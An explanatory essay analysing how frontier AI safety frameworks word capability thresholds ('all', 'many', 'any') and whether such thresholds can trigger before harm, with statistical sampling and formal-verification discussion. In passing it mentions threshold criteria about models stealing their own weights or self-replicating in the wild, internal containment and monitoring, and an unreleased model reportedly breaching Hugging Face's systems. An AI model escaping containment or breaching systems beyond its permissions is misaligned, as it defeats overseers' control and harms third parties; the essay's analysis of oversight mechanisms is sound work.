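# Universal conditions in AI risk thresholds and whether they can trigger in time

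## What is a capability threshold, and when must it trigger?

A capability threshold is a specified ability that obliges a developer to apply particular safeguards once its AI model reaches it. The ability might be helping a novice make a known biological weapon, or breaking into well-defended computer systems without human help. Developers of the most advanced ("frontier") models publish their thresholds in frontier safety frameworks, along with the tests they intend to run and the safeguards they intend to add. A threshold is triggered when the developer declares it met or acts as if it were.

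A capability threshold only works if it triggers early enough. Some thresholds are worded very broadly. For example, they require the model to carry out attacks "of all severity levels" or succeed against "many" protected systems. A company can run only a limited number of tests, and it is not obvious that any number could show that such a condition holds before someone is harmed.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, proposed safety frameworks for frontier AI in 2023, and the AI company Anthropic adopted one that September. By December 2025 twelve companies had published a framework, and nine of them used capability thresholds, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Anthropic (2026), announcing the third version of its own policy, described the founding principle as an if-then commitment, under which the company must introduce stricter safeguards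 if a model exceeds a certain capability level. In the original version, Anthropic undertook to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis of the policy.

A developer can argue that a weak model is safe because it cannot do the dangerous thing. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, calls this an *inability argument*. The promise is tied to capabilities because this argument no longer suffices once a model reaches the threshold, and the developer must then rely on safeguards.

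Frameworks began as voluntary promises, but lawmakers have built on them. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that explains their thresholds. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to define "measurable" risk tiers, which is a demanding requirement for thresholds that use words like "all" and "many".

### From test to safeguard

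OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (models speeding up AI research, including work on their own successors). In each area, OpenAI is concerned with severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI's announcement *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes High capability as one that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and Critical capability as one that could open unprecedented pathways. In cybersecurity, very roughly, a High model lets attackers do much more of what they already do, while a Critical model can, without human guidance, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems or devise and carry out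 a new kind of attack.

OpenAI's staff begin with automated tests. Each has an indicative threshold, a score that the company sets in advance and treats as evidence, not proof, that a model may have reached the capability threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from across the company. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", such as attacks by human experts, laboratory studies or an assessment by outsiders. The group only makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and can do so without the group's participation. A committee of the board can review that decision, and the board can reverse it. No score triggers the safeguards by itself. OpenAI describes the determination as a "holistic judgment" on all the available evidence,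 so people decide when the threshold has been crossed, and they may decide early or late.

At the High level, the company must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it releases the model. It might train the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitor how customers use it, or restrict some abilities to vetted users. It must also protect a High model against theft while developing it. At the Critical level, safeguards must sufficiently minimize the risk during development as well as before release, whether or not the company plans to release the model. In April 2025, OpenAI had not specified safeguards for the Critical level, and its rule was to halt further development until it had.

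The stricter rule exists because such a model could cause harm before it is launched. A thief could copy its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), an employee could misuse it, or the model itself could break into a computer system if it has tools and a network connection during training.

Three terms recur in the cyber tests. A zero-day is a software flaw that the software's maintainers don't know about and that has no fix. An exploit is a working method of taking advantage of a flaw. A hardened target is a system protected by several current security measures. Frameworks rarely define this last term further. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), on the first model the company placed at the Critical level, refers only to "well-protected systems".

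Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do. They switch off its refusals, give it good tools and run it at its highest settings. A proxy evaluation tests a related, safer or easier task in place of the capability of concern. For example, testers can't test a model on a working power station, so they give it a practice network or a browser on an isolated machine. Both elicitation and proxies bring uncertainty. OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound, because someone may later find a better way to use the same model, and it describes its automated tests as measuring proxies.

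### Every lock, some lock, many locks

Suppose a town agrees to hire night watchmen once a local burglar becomes skilled enough. Whether it hires them in time depends largely on how the council writes the condition.

An existential condition holds as soon as one member of a class satisfies it. For example, one opened lock proves that a particular burglar can open some lock in town. Disproving this takes more work, because a burglar who has failed at fifty locks may still open the fifty-first.

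"He can open every lock in town" is a universal condition, which holds only if something is true of every member of a class. Such a condition is harder to prove than to disprove, because one lock he can't open disproves it, while opening fifty doesn't prove it if there is a fifty-first. If the town has sixty locks, the council could in principle have him try them all. If the class is open-ended and includes locks that haven't been made yet, the testing can never be finished.

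"Many locks" falls somewhere in between, and its usefulness depends on whether the council gives a number. "Thirty of the sixty" is a partial condition, which is met when a stated number or share of its parts is met. Without a number, two honest councillors could disagree about whether twenty opened locks count as "many". The council could also write a probabilistic condition, such as hiring the watchmen once the estimated chance of a burglary this year passes 10 per cent. This requires a defensible estimate but not a completed list of locks.

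The choice between "every" and "some" therefore determines who benefits from incomplete evidence. If the council must act only when somebody has shown that the condition holds, then under "every" a single failure by the burglar is a reason to do nothing, while under "some" a single success requires the council to act. A developer testing its own model is in the same position as the council, and may also benefit commercially from delay.

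A universal capability condition requires that a model can do every task in a set, so one task it can't do is enough to show that the condition isn't met. But failing a test doesn't prove that the model can't do the task, because it might have succeeded with better tools. How strongly a failure counts against the condition therefore depends on how well the evaluators elicited the model's capabilities.

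### The timing requirement

Watchmen take time to hire. Lead time is the time needed between a trigger and the harm for safeguards to be put in place, and the requirement on any threshold is that

trigger date ≤ harm date − lead time.

If hiring takes three weeks and the first burglary will happen on 30 June, the council has to decide by 9 June. Nobody knows in advance when the harm will happen, so a careful developer works from the earliest plausible date.

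The trigger also lags behind the ability it is meant to detect. In the worst case a model gains the ability just after a round of tests. The developer then waits out the gap until the next round, runs the tests, decides what they mean, and only then starts installing safeguards. Safeguards arrive in time only if

gap between tests + time to run them + time to decide + time to install safeguards ≤ harm date − date the model gained the ability.

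The right-hand side is the time between the ability appearing and the harm occurring. The terms on the left are delays, each with its own causes.

The time between tests varies by company. In the policies that METR compared, the South Korean company Naver aims to evaluate its systems quarterly, or sooner if performance has risen sixfold, and Microsoft repeats its first-stage assessment at least every six months. Google DeepMind assesses a new model at its first external deployment, and later versions when they show meaningful new capabilities. It also sets "alert thresholds", which are lower thresholds meant to flag a level that a model may reach before the next assessment. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of company policies, objects that testing should not depend on noticing a jump in capability, because by then the jump may be too large for the safeguards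 to handle. It adds that Google DeepMind leaves its "safety buffer" undefined. Alert thresholds are the right approach because they trigger earlier to make up for the time between tests, but outsiders can't tell whether they trigger early enough without a figure for the buffer.

Running the tests can take days or many months. Automated cyber tests are quick, but biology tests are slower. Anthropic supported an extensive trial in a working laboratory and reported that more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

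OpenAI's framework allows a fast track for urgent decisions but sets no deadline for them. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out Critical capability in its Astra model. It began tightening controls then, and concluded twenty-five days later that Astra met the threshold.

Installing safeguards has the widest range of lead times. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused part of its training for two weeks that summer to strengthen its research environments, and kept other work on hold for longer. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND on protecting model weights, in which the highest standard, aimed at the most capable state attackers, is "currently not possible". If a safeguard is impossible, the lead time is infinite, and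 the only trigger early enough is one that stops the model from being built.

A developer can shorten the total time by doing steps in parallel. OpenAI commits to starting work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, before any formal finding. Halting development also helps, by postponing any harm that further work would have caused, but it does nothing about the risk that someone steals an existing model.

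The difference between High and Critical also matters most here. If the harm can happen only after release, the developer controls when it can begin, because it can hold the model back until the safeguards are ready. Slow testing then costs money but doesn't reduce safety. If the harm can begin inside the laboratory, the window may be close to zero, and a trigger that requires proof of the ability will be late however efficient the company is. The trigger would have to be based on a leading indicator, a measurement that usually changes before the harm or capability of concern arrives.

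### Never true, never shown, shown too late

A threshold can fail to protect anyone for three separate reasons, and the repairs differ.

A threshold's condition may be impossible to meet. Suppose a town council will send watchmen only when a burglar can open every lock, but one door in town is bricked up. The burglar could improve for years and the watchmen would never be sent. Similarly, an AI threshold that required working exploits for all software could never be met if even one program in the world had no exploitable flaw. OpenAI uses the phrase "all software" to describe the risk behind its Critical cyber threshold, but not in the threshold itself, so this objection would have to address the threshold's narrower wording. A condition that can never be met has to be rewritten, because more testing cannot fix it.

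A condition may also be true while nobody can show that it is. Anthropic describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests is not a strong argument that the risk is high. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets its legal duties, similarly states that some evaluations can help to rule a threshold out, but that passing them does not establish that the model has reached it. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds that the company cannot yet give highly specific detail in advance on which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a risk threshold. Better tests would help, and so would shifting the burden of proof with a rule-out test, which is meant to show that a model lacks a capability.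 Failure to show this would then count as a reason to act.

Finally, the proof may arrive too late to be useful. One of OpenAI's conditions for Critical self-improvement is that AI produces a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for example in four weeks, "sustainably for several months". At that pace, a three-month wait would allow about three new generations of model before the condition was met. OpenAI labels this a lagging indicator, meaning a measurement that confirms a harm or state only after it has arrived, and offers a superhuman research agent as an alternative, leading indicator. Either is enough, so OpenAI need not wait for the lagging indicator if it can recognise the leading one. Anthropic addresses the same problem differently, saying of its own threshold for automated research that it may be sensible to add earlier or easier-to-measure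 thresholds with less demanding safeguards.

If testing cannot show that a model meets a threshold condition, a real incident may show it, but too late. For example, if no evaluation can establish that a model is able to break into many hardened systems, a real attack that breaks into many of them would still establish it.

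## What do the thresholds say, and how many targets do their words require?

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published on 18 December 2023, said a model met the Critical cyber threshold if it could, with no human help, produce working zero-days "of all severity levels, across all software projects". Read literally, that wording required the model to succeed against every piece of software in existence. Version 2, dated 15 April 2025, kept "all severity levels" but replaced "across all software projects" with "in many hardened real-world critical systems".

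Both versions also give a second way to reach Critical, in identical words. A model qualifies if, given only a high-level goal, it can plan and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets".

The 2025 document keeps "all software" only in its description of the risk. There, OpenAI softened the 2023 claim that such exploits "would lead to catastrophe" to "could". None of OpenAI's threshold tables from 2023, 2025 or 2026 contains the phrase "any target", which appears below only as an illustration.

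The 2025 clause now also has a legal role. OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May to meet Californian and European requirements, and the framework's top cyber tier repeats the clause almost word for word. This framework covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, whereas the Preparedness Framework is about thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI calls the cyber tiers "measurable thresholds" but doesn't give a number for "many".

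When OpenAI declared in September 2026 that its Astra model had reached Critical, it quoted both routes in full and also said, in plainer language, that Astra could find unknown flaws and exploit them "across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step". This paraphrase omits "all severity levels" and the requirement that the systems be critical. That makes it easier to meet than the official condition, and arguably more sensible.

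### Biology, persuasion and AI research

The 2023 framework also had a universal condition in its weapons category. One way for a model to reach Critical was to provide help that "enables anyone" to create a known chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threat. OpenAI's stated reason was that this would "maximally extend accessibility", so "anyone" presumably meant every person, however unskilled. On that reading, a model would not have met the condition if there was even one person it couldn't enable to create such a threat.

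OpenAI removed that route in 2025. The two routes that remain at Critical are existential, meaning that a single case is enough to satisfy them. A model qualifies if it can enable "an expert" to develop "a highly dangerous novel threat vector", such as a new pathogen as dangerous as those in the US Centers for Disease Control's top category. It also qualifies if, connected to the right equipment, it can complete the whole engineering or synthesis cycle of a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention.

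The High threshold for biology and chemistry is less clear. The model must give meaningful help to "novice" actors in creating known threats, and OpenAI defines a novice as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background". The word "anyone" only defines who counts as a novice, so it doesn't specify how many novices have to succeed.

The 2025 revision also removed an early warning. In the 2023 version, a model reached High if it enabled an expert to develop a novel threat, even a weak one, because OpenAI regarded this as "a leading indicator for catastrophic new threats". The 2025 High threshold covers only known threats. The ability to help an expert develop a weak but novel weapon would no longer be enough to reach any threshold.

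In 2023, OpenAI treated persuasion as a separate category. A model was Critical if it could "convince almost anyone" to act on a belief that ran against their own interest. "Almost anyone" allows for exceptions, so one person who resisted wouldn't keep a model below the threshold. In this respect the wording is better than "anyone" or "all software projects". It is like a partial condition without a number, since OpenAI didn't state whether "almost anyone" meant 90 or 99.9 per cent of people. OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025, saying that persuasion risks didn't meet its criteria for severe harm.

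The AI research threshold, by contrast, became harder to reach. In 2023, a model was Critical if it could "conduct AI research fully autonomously", and OpenAI's example was finding and validating a single improvement that doubled computing efficiency. A model was also Critical if it could profitably survive and copy itself "in the wild", or steal its own weights despite current security. The 2025 version requires either a superhuman research agent or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for months.

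OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement is an impact equivalent to giving "every OpenAI researcher" a highly performant mid-career engineer as an assistant. Despite the word "every", this isn't a universal condition, because it measures total benefit and doesn't require the company to check that each researcher benefited.

### Other developers

Anthropic defines its AI research threshold by a rate of progress. Version 2.1 of its policy, from 31 March 2025, had two levels, the lower for fully automating entry-level research and the higher for a "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". Version 3.0, from 24 February 2026, referred to AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". This wording was ambiguous even without an "all" or a "many". Readers pointed out that it could mean doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve or doubling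 researchers' productivity. Doubling productivity may not double the rate of improvement, because researchers may still have to wait for computing power. Version 3.1, from 2 April, specified that the threshold refers to the rate at which capabilities improve.

Anthropic has continued to revise the wording. In version 3.3, from 26 May 2026, it changed its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons to better track "the threat model of concern". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists updates to that threshold and to the one for AI research.

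The rate-of-progress wording has since allowed Anthropic to declare the threshold met without showing that any existing model had reached it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic stated in a securities filing on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected "from future models and our overall rate of progress". A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. Zinner notes that both can be true, since the earlier statement concerns a single model and the filing concerns where the company expects its research to go.

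In the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, a model reaches the cyber threshold if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause additional expected harm at severe scale. The weapons threshold has a similar form. Expected harm is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, so both conditions are probabilistic, though Google DeepMind gives no figure for either. One of the AI research thresholds instead requires that a model can fully automate the work of any team of Google researchers focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost.

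The frameworks that Meta and Amazon published in February 2025 lean towards thresholds that a single case could meet. One of Meta's cyber thresholds is the automated, end-to-end compromise of a corporate-scale network protected to best-practice standards, for example one that is fully patched. Compromising one such network would meet it. A model meets Amazon's weapons threshold if it enables a non-expert to produce and deploy a weapon reliably. One non-expert may be enough, but "reliably" implies a success rate, which Amazon doesn't specify.

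The table sorts the main conditions by what they require. Some fit two classes, because the wording supports two readings.

| Framework | Condition | Class |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2023 | Cyber, Critical: zero-days "across all software projects" | Universal |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Cyber, Critical, first route: "all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" | "Many", with a universal condition inside it |
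| OpenAI, 2023 and 2025 | Cyber, Critical, second route: novel strategies "against hardened targets" | Existential, on the weaker reading |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Cyber, High: automated operations against "reasonably hardened targets" | Existential, on the weaker reading |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | Weapons, Critical: "enables anyone" | Universal |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biology, High: help to "novice" actors | Unclear, from existential to universal |
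| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biology, Critical: "an expert" and one novel threat | Existential |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | Persuasion, Critical: "almost anyone" | Partial in form, with no number |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | AI research, Critical: autonomous research, such as one doubling of efficiency | Existential |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | AI research, Critical: a generation of progress in a fifth of the time | Existential, with a stated rate |
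| OpenAI, May 2026 | Loss of control, top tier: better than top experts at "most complex projects" | Partial (more than half), with no list of projects |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | AI research: doubled rate of progress in AI capabilities | Existential, with a stated rate |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Cyber: additional expected harm at severe scale | Probabilistic, with no number |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | AI research: automates the work of any team | Universal or existential |
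| Meta, February 2025 | Cyber: compromise of a well-protected corporate network | Existential |
| Amazon, February 2025 | Weapons: a non-expert succeeds reliably | Existential, with an unstated probability |

Strictly universal conditions are rare, and the two clearest were both in OpenAI's 2023 text. Conditions without numbers are much more common. Those with numbers measure speed, and none in the table states how many targets or people a model must succeed with.

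### How many exploits is "all severity levels in many systems"?

The wording of the first route to OpenAI's Critical cyber level includes both "all" and "many", and its meaning depends on the order in which a reader applies them. Let E(s, v) mean that the model can, without human intervention, find and develop a working zero-day exploit of severity v in system s.

On the strict reading, the model must manage every severity in each of many systems:

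there are many systems s such that, for every severity v, E(s, v).

On the loose reading, the model must be able to exploit many systems, and every severity must turn up somewhere among them:

there is a group of many systems such that

- for each system s in the group, there is some severity v with E(s, v), and
- for each severity v, there is some system s in the group with E(s, v).

Suppose "many" means ten and there are four severity levels (low, medium, high and critical, as on the scale the security industry commonly uses). The strict reading then requires forty exploits, four in each of ten systems. The loose reading requires ten, one in each system, as long as all four levels appear. Any set of exploits that meets the strict reading also meets the loose one, but the reverse isn't true.

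Under both readings, a model that broke into a thousand hardened systems, always through a critical-severity flaw, would not meet the threshold, because it had never produced a low-severity exploit. OpenAI can hardly want that, so by "all severity levels" it probably means "up to and including the most severe", to stop a model from qualifying on minor flaws alone. On this third reading, ten critical exploits in ten systems would be enough. The official text doesn't settle which reading is correct. The simplest fix would be to delete "all severity levels" and name the lowest severity that counts.

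It is also unclear what counts as one system. A model that exploits a flaw in an operating system used by thousands of hospitals and power stations could be counted as exploiting one product or thousands of installations. If OpenAI counts products, the model would have to start again on nine more pieces of software. If it counts installations, a single exploit might meet the "many" requirement. The number of installations is a better guide to the damage, though counting products better reflects the model's skill.

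The second route makes some of this less important, because the two routes are joined by "or" and a model reaches Critical as soon as it satisfies either. To show that a model is below Critical, OpenAI therefore has to show that it satisfies neither route. If OpenAI put the chance that the model satisfies the first route at 10 per cent and the second at 30 per cent, the chance that the model is at Critical would be at least 30 per cent, and 40 per cent if the model could not satisfy both.

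The second route refers only to "hardened targets", without "all" or "many". This could mean hardened targets in general, which would require broad success, or equally some hardened targets, which would require only a couple of successful attacks. On the weaker reading, the Critical threshold as a whole is close to an existential condition, and most of the difficulty is in deciding whether a strategy is "novel" and a target "hardened".

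### Why "any target" could mean one target or all of them

"Any" is a worse word for a threshold than "all" because it can mean either "every" or "some". Suppose a rule were "If the model can break into any hardened target, stop training." Two engineers could both read this correctly, yet one might stop training once the model could break into one target, while the other might continue until it could break into whichever target the testers chose.

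The ambiguity arises because a threshold is the "if" half of an if-then rule. Let B(x) mean that the model can break into target x. The first engineer takes "any" to cover the whole rule:

for every x, if B(x), then stop.

This is logically equivalent to:

if there is some x with B(x), then stop.

The second engineer applies "any" only to the "if" half:

if, for every x, B(x), then stop.

With a thousand targets, the first version triggers after one success and the second after a thousand.

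OpenAI's 2023 framework used "any" in both senses. Its procedural commitments applied "when any of the tracked risk categories increase in severity", and OpenAI made clear that this meant at least one category by adding "rather than only when they all increase together". A few pages later, "anyone" in the phrase "enables anyone" meant "every person". Google DeepMind's threshold about automating the work of any team has no such clarification. It most naturally means that the model could replace whichever team one picked, but a cautious reader could argue that replacing one team is enough, which might happen many months earlier.

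### Did OpenAI set the bar too high in 2025?

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a long commentary on the 2025 revision, Zvi Mowshowitz judged the cyber thresholds "reworded but essentially unchanged". The first route changed a great deal, since "many hardened systems" is a far weaker requirement than "all software projects". But the second route did not change, and if it was always the easier of the two, the level at which a model becomes Critical hardly moved and Mowshowitz is right about the effect.

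Mowshowitz worried that the High threshold for cyber might be set too high, and that models might pass quickly from High to Critical, in which case reaching High would give little warning of Critical. Mowshowitz objected more sharply to the self-improvement thresholds. Mowshowitz thought a superhuman research scientist was a "super high" bar, well above the 2023 conditions, which were already "five alarm fires", and that the alternative condition, months of accelerated progress, would come "way too late". By Mowshowitz's count, at least four generations of model could pass before OpenAI noticed, because each new model would help build the next. Mowshowitz approved of the new biological thresholds but strongly opposed dropping persuasion, because people already influenced by a highly persuasive model might not want to stop it.

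Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety commitments, made related criticisms in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, calling the High cyber threshold "pretty vague" and the Critical one "extremely high". The High threshold requires a model to automate operations or the discovery of flaws, but Stein-Perlman pointed out that AI might greatly strengthen human attackers before it automated anything. Stein-Perlman also found it unclear whether the High biology threshold meant enabling "0.01% or 100% of novices". Unlike the other critic, Stein-Perlman thought it right to drop persuasion and found the High threshold for self-improvement low enough.

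There is a good case for setting Critical high. OpenAI reserves the level for "a qualitatively new threat vector for severe harm with no ready precedent", and attaches its strictest duties to it. A condition that one success could satisfy would often cover capabilities with plenty of precedent, since human specialists already break into hardened products. The 2023 framework gave the example of an exploit that takes over an iPhone without any action by its owner. It described such exploits as scarce and valuable, and placed the ability to develop them at High. People can't produce them on demand for a large share of the world's important systems, and words like "many" and "all" are an attempt to describe that difference in scale. If OpenAI halted development whenever a model matched one skilled human, it would be using its strictest measure on a familiar risk, and might be less willing to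 use it for an unfamiliar one.

Broad wording also lasts longer than a list. If the framework had named twenty programs in 2023, developers could have trained models on those twenty, and some of the programs might have been obsolete by 2026.

These arguments support a high bar, but not leaving out the number. OpenAI could have written "ten of twenty products, chosen by outsiders shortly before the test" and kept both the severity and the flexibility. A high bar also doesn't help if the company waits for proof that a model has cleared it. Mowshowitz thought thresholds this high make sense only if the company puts safeguards in place when it thinks a model might reach them.

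### The promised rewrite

On 18 August 2026, eleven days after announcing that it couldn't rule out Critical capability in Astra, OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework to cover training as well as deployment and to better reflect what future models can do. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* described this as a rewrite already in progress. The headline refers to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, whose systems another unreleased OpenAI model had recently breached. Axios added that most of the framework dates from 2023, when OpenAI called its risk levels "speculative".

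OpenAI appears not to have published the new version by early December 2026. It applied the April 2025 wording when it declared Astra Critical on 1 September. On 18 November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes containment during research, monitoring during internal use and protection against misuse after release. So the official test for a Critical cyber model still seems to be the 2025 clause, which gives no number for "many" and leaves "all severity levels" open to three readings.

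## Can tests show that a model can break into every target?

If the class of targets is open-ended, no finite number of tests can show that a model can break into every one. Karl Popper made the general point about scientific laws in the 1930s. A single black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, but no number of white swans can verify it. The reverse holds for claims that something exists. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that failing to see a unicorn in one place doesn't show that there are none elsewhere.

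Testers can check a universal claim if the class of targets is small and fixed. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that Anthropic's model could find and exploit zero-days "in every major operating system and every major web browser". Testers can check that claim because there are only a few major operating systems and browsers. They could not do the same for "all software projects", the phrase in OpenAI's 2023 framework, because people start new projects every day.

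Abilities are also harder to observe than the colour of swans, since a model that fails a test might have passed with better tools. So tests can neither prove nor conclusively refute the claim that a model can break into every target. Conclusively refuting it would require a proof that some target has no exploitable flaw.

### How many successes would be enough?

Testers could settle for showing that a model can break into nearly every target. Suppose they draw targets at random from a defined population, and the model can break into a share R of that population. The chance that it succeeds on n targets in a row is Rⁿ. To support the claim that its success rate is at least R with 95 per cent confidence, the testers need a run of successes so long that a model with a rate of exactly R would manage it at most 5 per cent of the time:

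Rⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ log 0.05 / log R.

Engineers use the same formula to show that manufactured parts are reliable. In ReliaWiki's *Non-Parametric Binomial Test Design Example*, 11 parts must all pass to demonstrate 80 per cent reliability at 90 per cent confidence. At 95 per cent confidence, demonstrating a 95 per cent success rate takes 59 successes in a row, and demonstrating a 99.9 per cent rate takes 2,995. The Python library `reliability` also gives 2,995 for a batch of parts.

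| Success rate to be shown | Successes in a row needed | Chance that a model with a 5% success rate succeeds at least once in that many tries |
|---|---|---|
| At least 50% | 5 | 23% |
| At least 80% | 14 | 51% |
| At least 90% | 29 | 77% |
| At least 95% | 59 | 95% |
| At least 99% | 299 | Over 99.9% |
| At least 99.9% | 2,995 | Over 99.9% |
| 100%, in an open class | No number is enough | – |

A model is very unlikely to pass the 59-target test by luck. One that can break into 80 per cent of targets would pass about twice in a million tries. But even a very capable model, one that can break into 99 per cent of targets, would miss at least one and fail the test about 45 per cent of the time. Testers can allow for one failure by extending the test to 93 targets.

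Success on a sample of targets does not show that a model can break into every target. If a model can break into all but one of sixty targets, testers must try 57 at random to have a 95 per cent chance of including the exception. With ten thousand targets, they must try 9,500. Sampling therefore saves little work over testing every target when there is only one exception.

The last column of the table shows that an existential condition is much easier to test. With the same 59 targets, a model that can break into only one in twenty has a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. (If it never succeeded, the testers still couldn't rule out a rate just under 5 per cent.) Such a model would be far from meeting a universal condition, but an attacker who used it against a thousand hardened systems could expect to break into about fifty.

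Anthropic's figures show a similar gap. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points, the places where a program takes in outside data, in about a thousand open-source projects. The model gained full control of the program's execution on ten separate, fully patched targets, which is at most about 1 per cent of the projects. That result falls far short of a universal condition. It would still meet an existential condition covering those projects, which requires only one success, and a partial condition that set "many" at ten.

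### Why real test sets don't fit the formula

The formula assumes a defined population, random sampling and independent results, and tests of cyber capability usually lack all three.

OpenAI's 2025 threshold refers to "hardened real-world critical systems", but nobody has a list of these to draw from. Any list would also keep changing, partly because testers normally report the flaws they find and the maintainers then fix them, which changes the targets.

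Testers also choose targets for practical reasons. Carlini and colleagues focused on errors in how programs handle memory, in part because such errors are easy to verify and the team knew how to exploit them. They had the model rank the files in each project by how likely they were to contain a flaw, and started with the likeliest. These choices help testers find flaws, but the results don't show how often the model would succeed on a typical system. The success rate in tests could be too high, because open-source code is easier to study than a closed industrial system, or too low, because a heavily audited browser probably has fewer flaws left than an obscure controller in a water plant.

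The assumption that trials are independent may be the one that fails worst. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* describes a benchmark that Anthropic built from 50 known flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript. Mythos Preview had five attempts at each flaw and produced a working exploit in 181 of the 250 trials, or 72 per cent. If all 250 trials were independent, the margin of error would put the true rate between roughly 67 and 78 per cent. If the five attempts at a flaw nearly always ended the same way, the trials would amount to only about 50 independent results, and the range would widen to between 60 and 85 per cent. The benchmark also covers only one browser, which makes it a sample of one for browsers in general. OpenAI built a similar benchmark for Astra from 20 recently disclosed flaws, all in V8, the JavaScript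 engine that Google's Chrome uses.

Even a test on 59 products could provide much less evidence than it seems to, because products share code. Suppose the 59 fell into twelve families, and every product in a family had the same weak component. A model that broke into all 59 would in effect have succeeded only twelve times, which supports a success rate of at least about 78 per cent, not 95.

### Some programs may have no flaw to find

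Read literally, "all software projects" includes a program that takes no input and only prints "hello". That program has nothing to exploit, so no model could have met OpenAI's 2023 condition, however dangerous it became. A sensible reader would exclude trivial programs, but the same problem arises with important software.

The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that controls what other programs can reach). Its developers produced a computer-checked mathematical proof that the code behaves as specified. According to the seL4 project, the proofs also imply that the kernel is free of whole classes of common errors. Attackers have for decades relied on one of these, the buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it.

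seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the proofs' limits and says that even with a mathematical proof "there are no absolute guarantees about the physical world". The proofs hold only if the hardware works correctly and about 340 lines of hand-written low-level code (in the version for ARM processors) are right. They don't cover about 1,200 lines of code that start the kernel. The proof that secrets don't leak doesn't cover timing, so an attacker might still infer a secret from how long an operation takes.

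Proofs like this used to take experts years, so few programs had them. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its model Claude, in collaboration with the company Theorem, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks. For each of 239 entry points, Claude proved that the program would exit normally, without a crash or memory error, on any input under 64 megabytes. A separate proof checker, Rocq, confirmed the proofs.

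These results apply to a model of a single-threaded program running on one type of processor (RISC-V) with a fixed amount of memory. They cover only the chosen entry points and don't rule out other kinds of bug, so they don't show that the 123 libraries are secure in general. Claude patched flaws in some of the libraries along the way, and it couldn't complete a proof for some other targets.

Software with a correct proof can also fail because of a flaw in code the proof doesn't cover. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes testing a verified version of the compression library zlib with generated inputs, which exposed a buffer overflow in the runtime of Lean, the language used for the proof. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) makes the general point that a checked proof verifies only its own model and specification. Tolmach and Klaus work for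 a company that sells verification services, so they have an interest in stressing what a cheap automated proof leaves undone, but the limits of the seL4 and Claude proofs support their point.

seL4 may therefore not be a counterexample to "a model can break into all software", because an attacker might get in through the start-up code or the hardware. But either possibility is a problem for a strict universal condition. If seL4 has no exploitable flaw, no model will ever meet the condition. If it does have one, nobody can show that a model meets the condition until the model finds that flaw and one in every other system with comparable protection.

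As proofs become easier to produce, this problem gets worse, because each newly verified program is another possible exception to "all". Yet a model that could break into everything except a few hundred verified programs would be almost as dangerous as one that could break into those too. OpenAI's 2025 wording avoids most of this problem by requiring only "many" systems. A milder form remains if "all severity levels" is read strictly, because a system whose only flaw is critical has no low-severity flaw for the model to exploit.

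### What Rice's theorem does and doesn't imply

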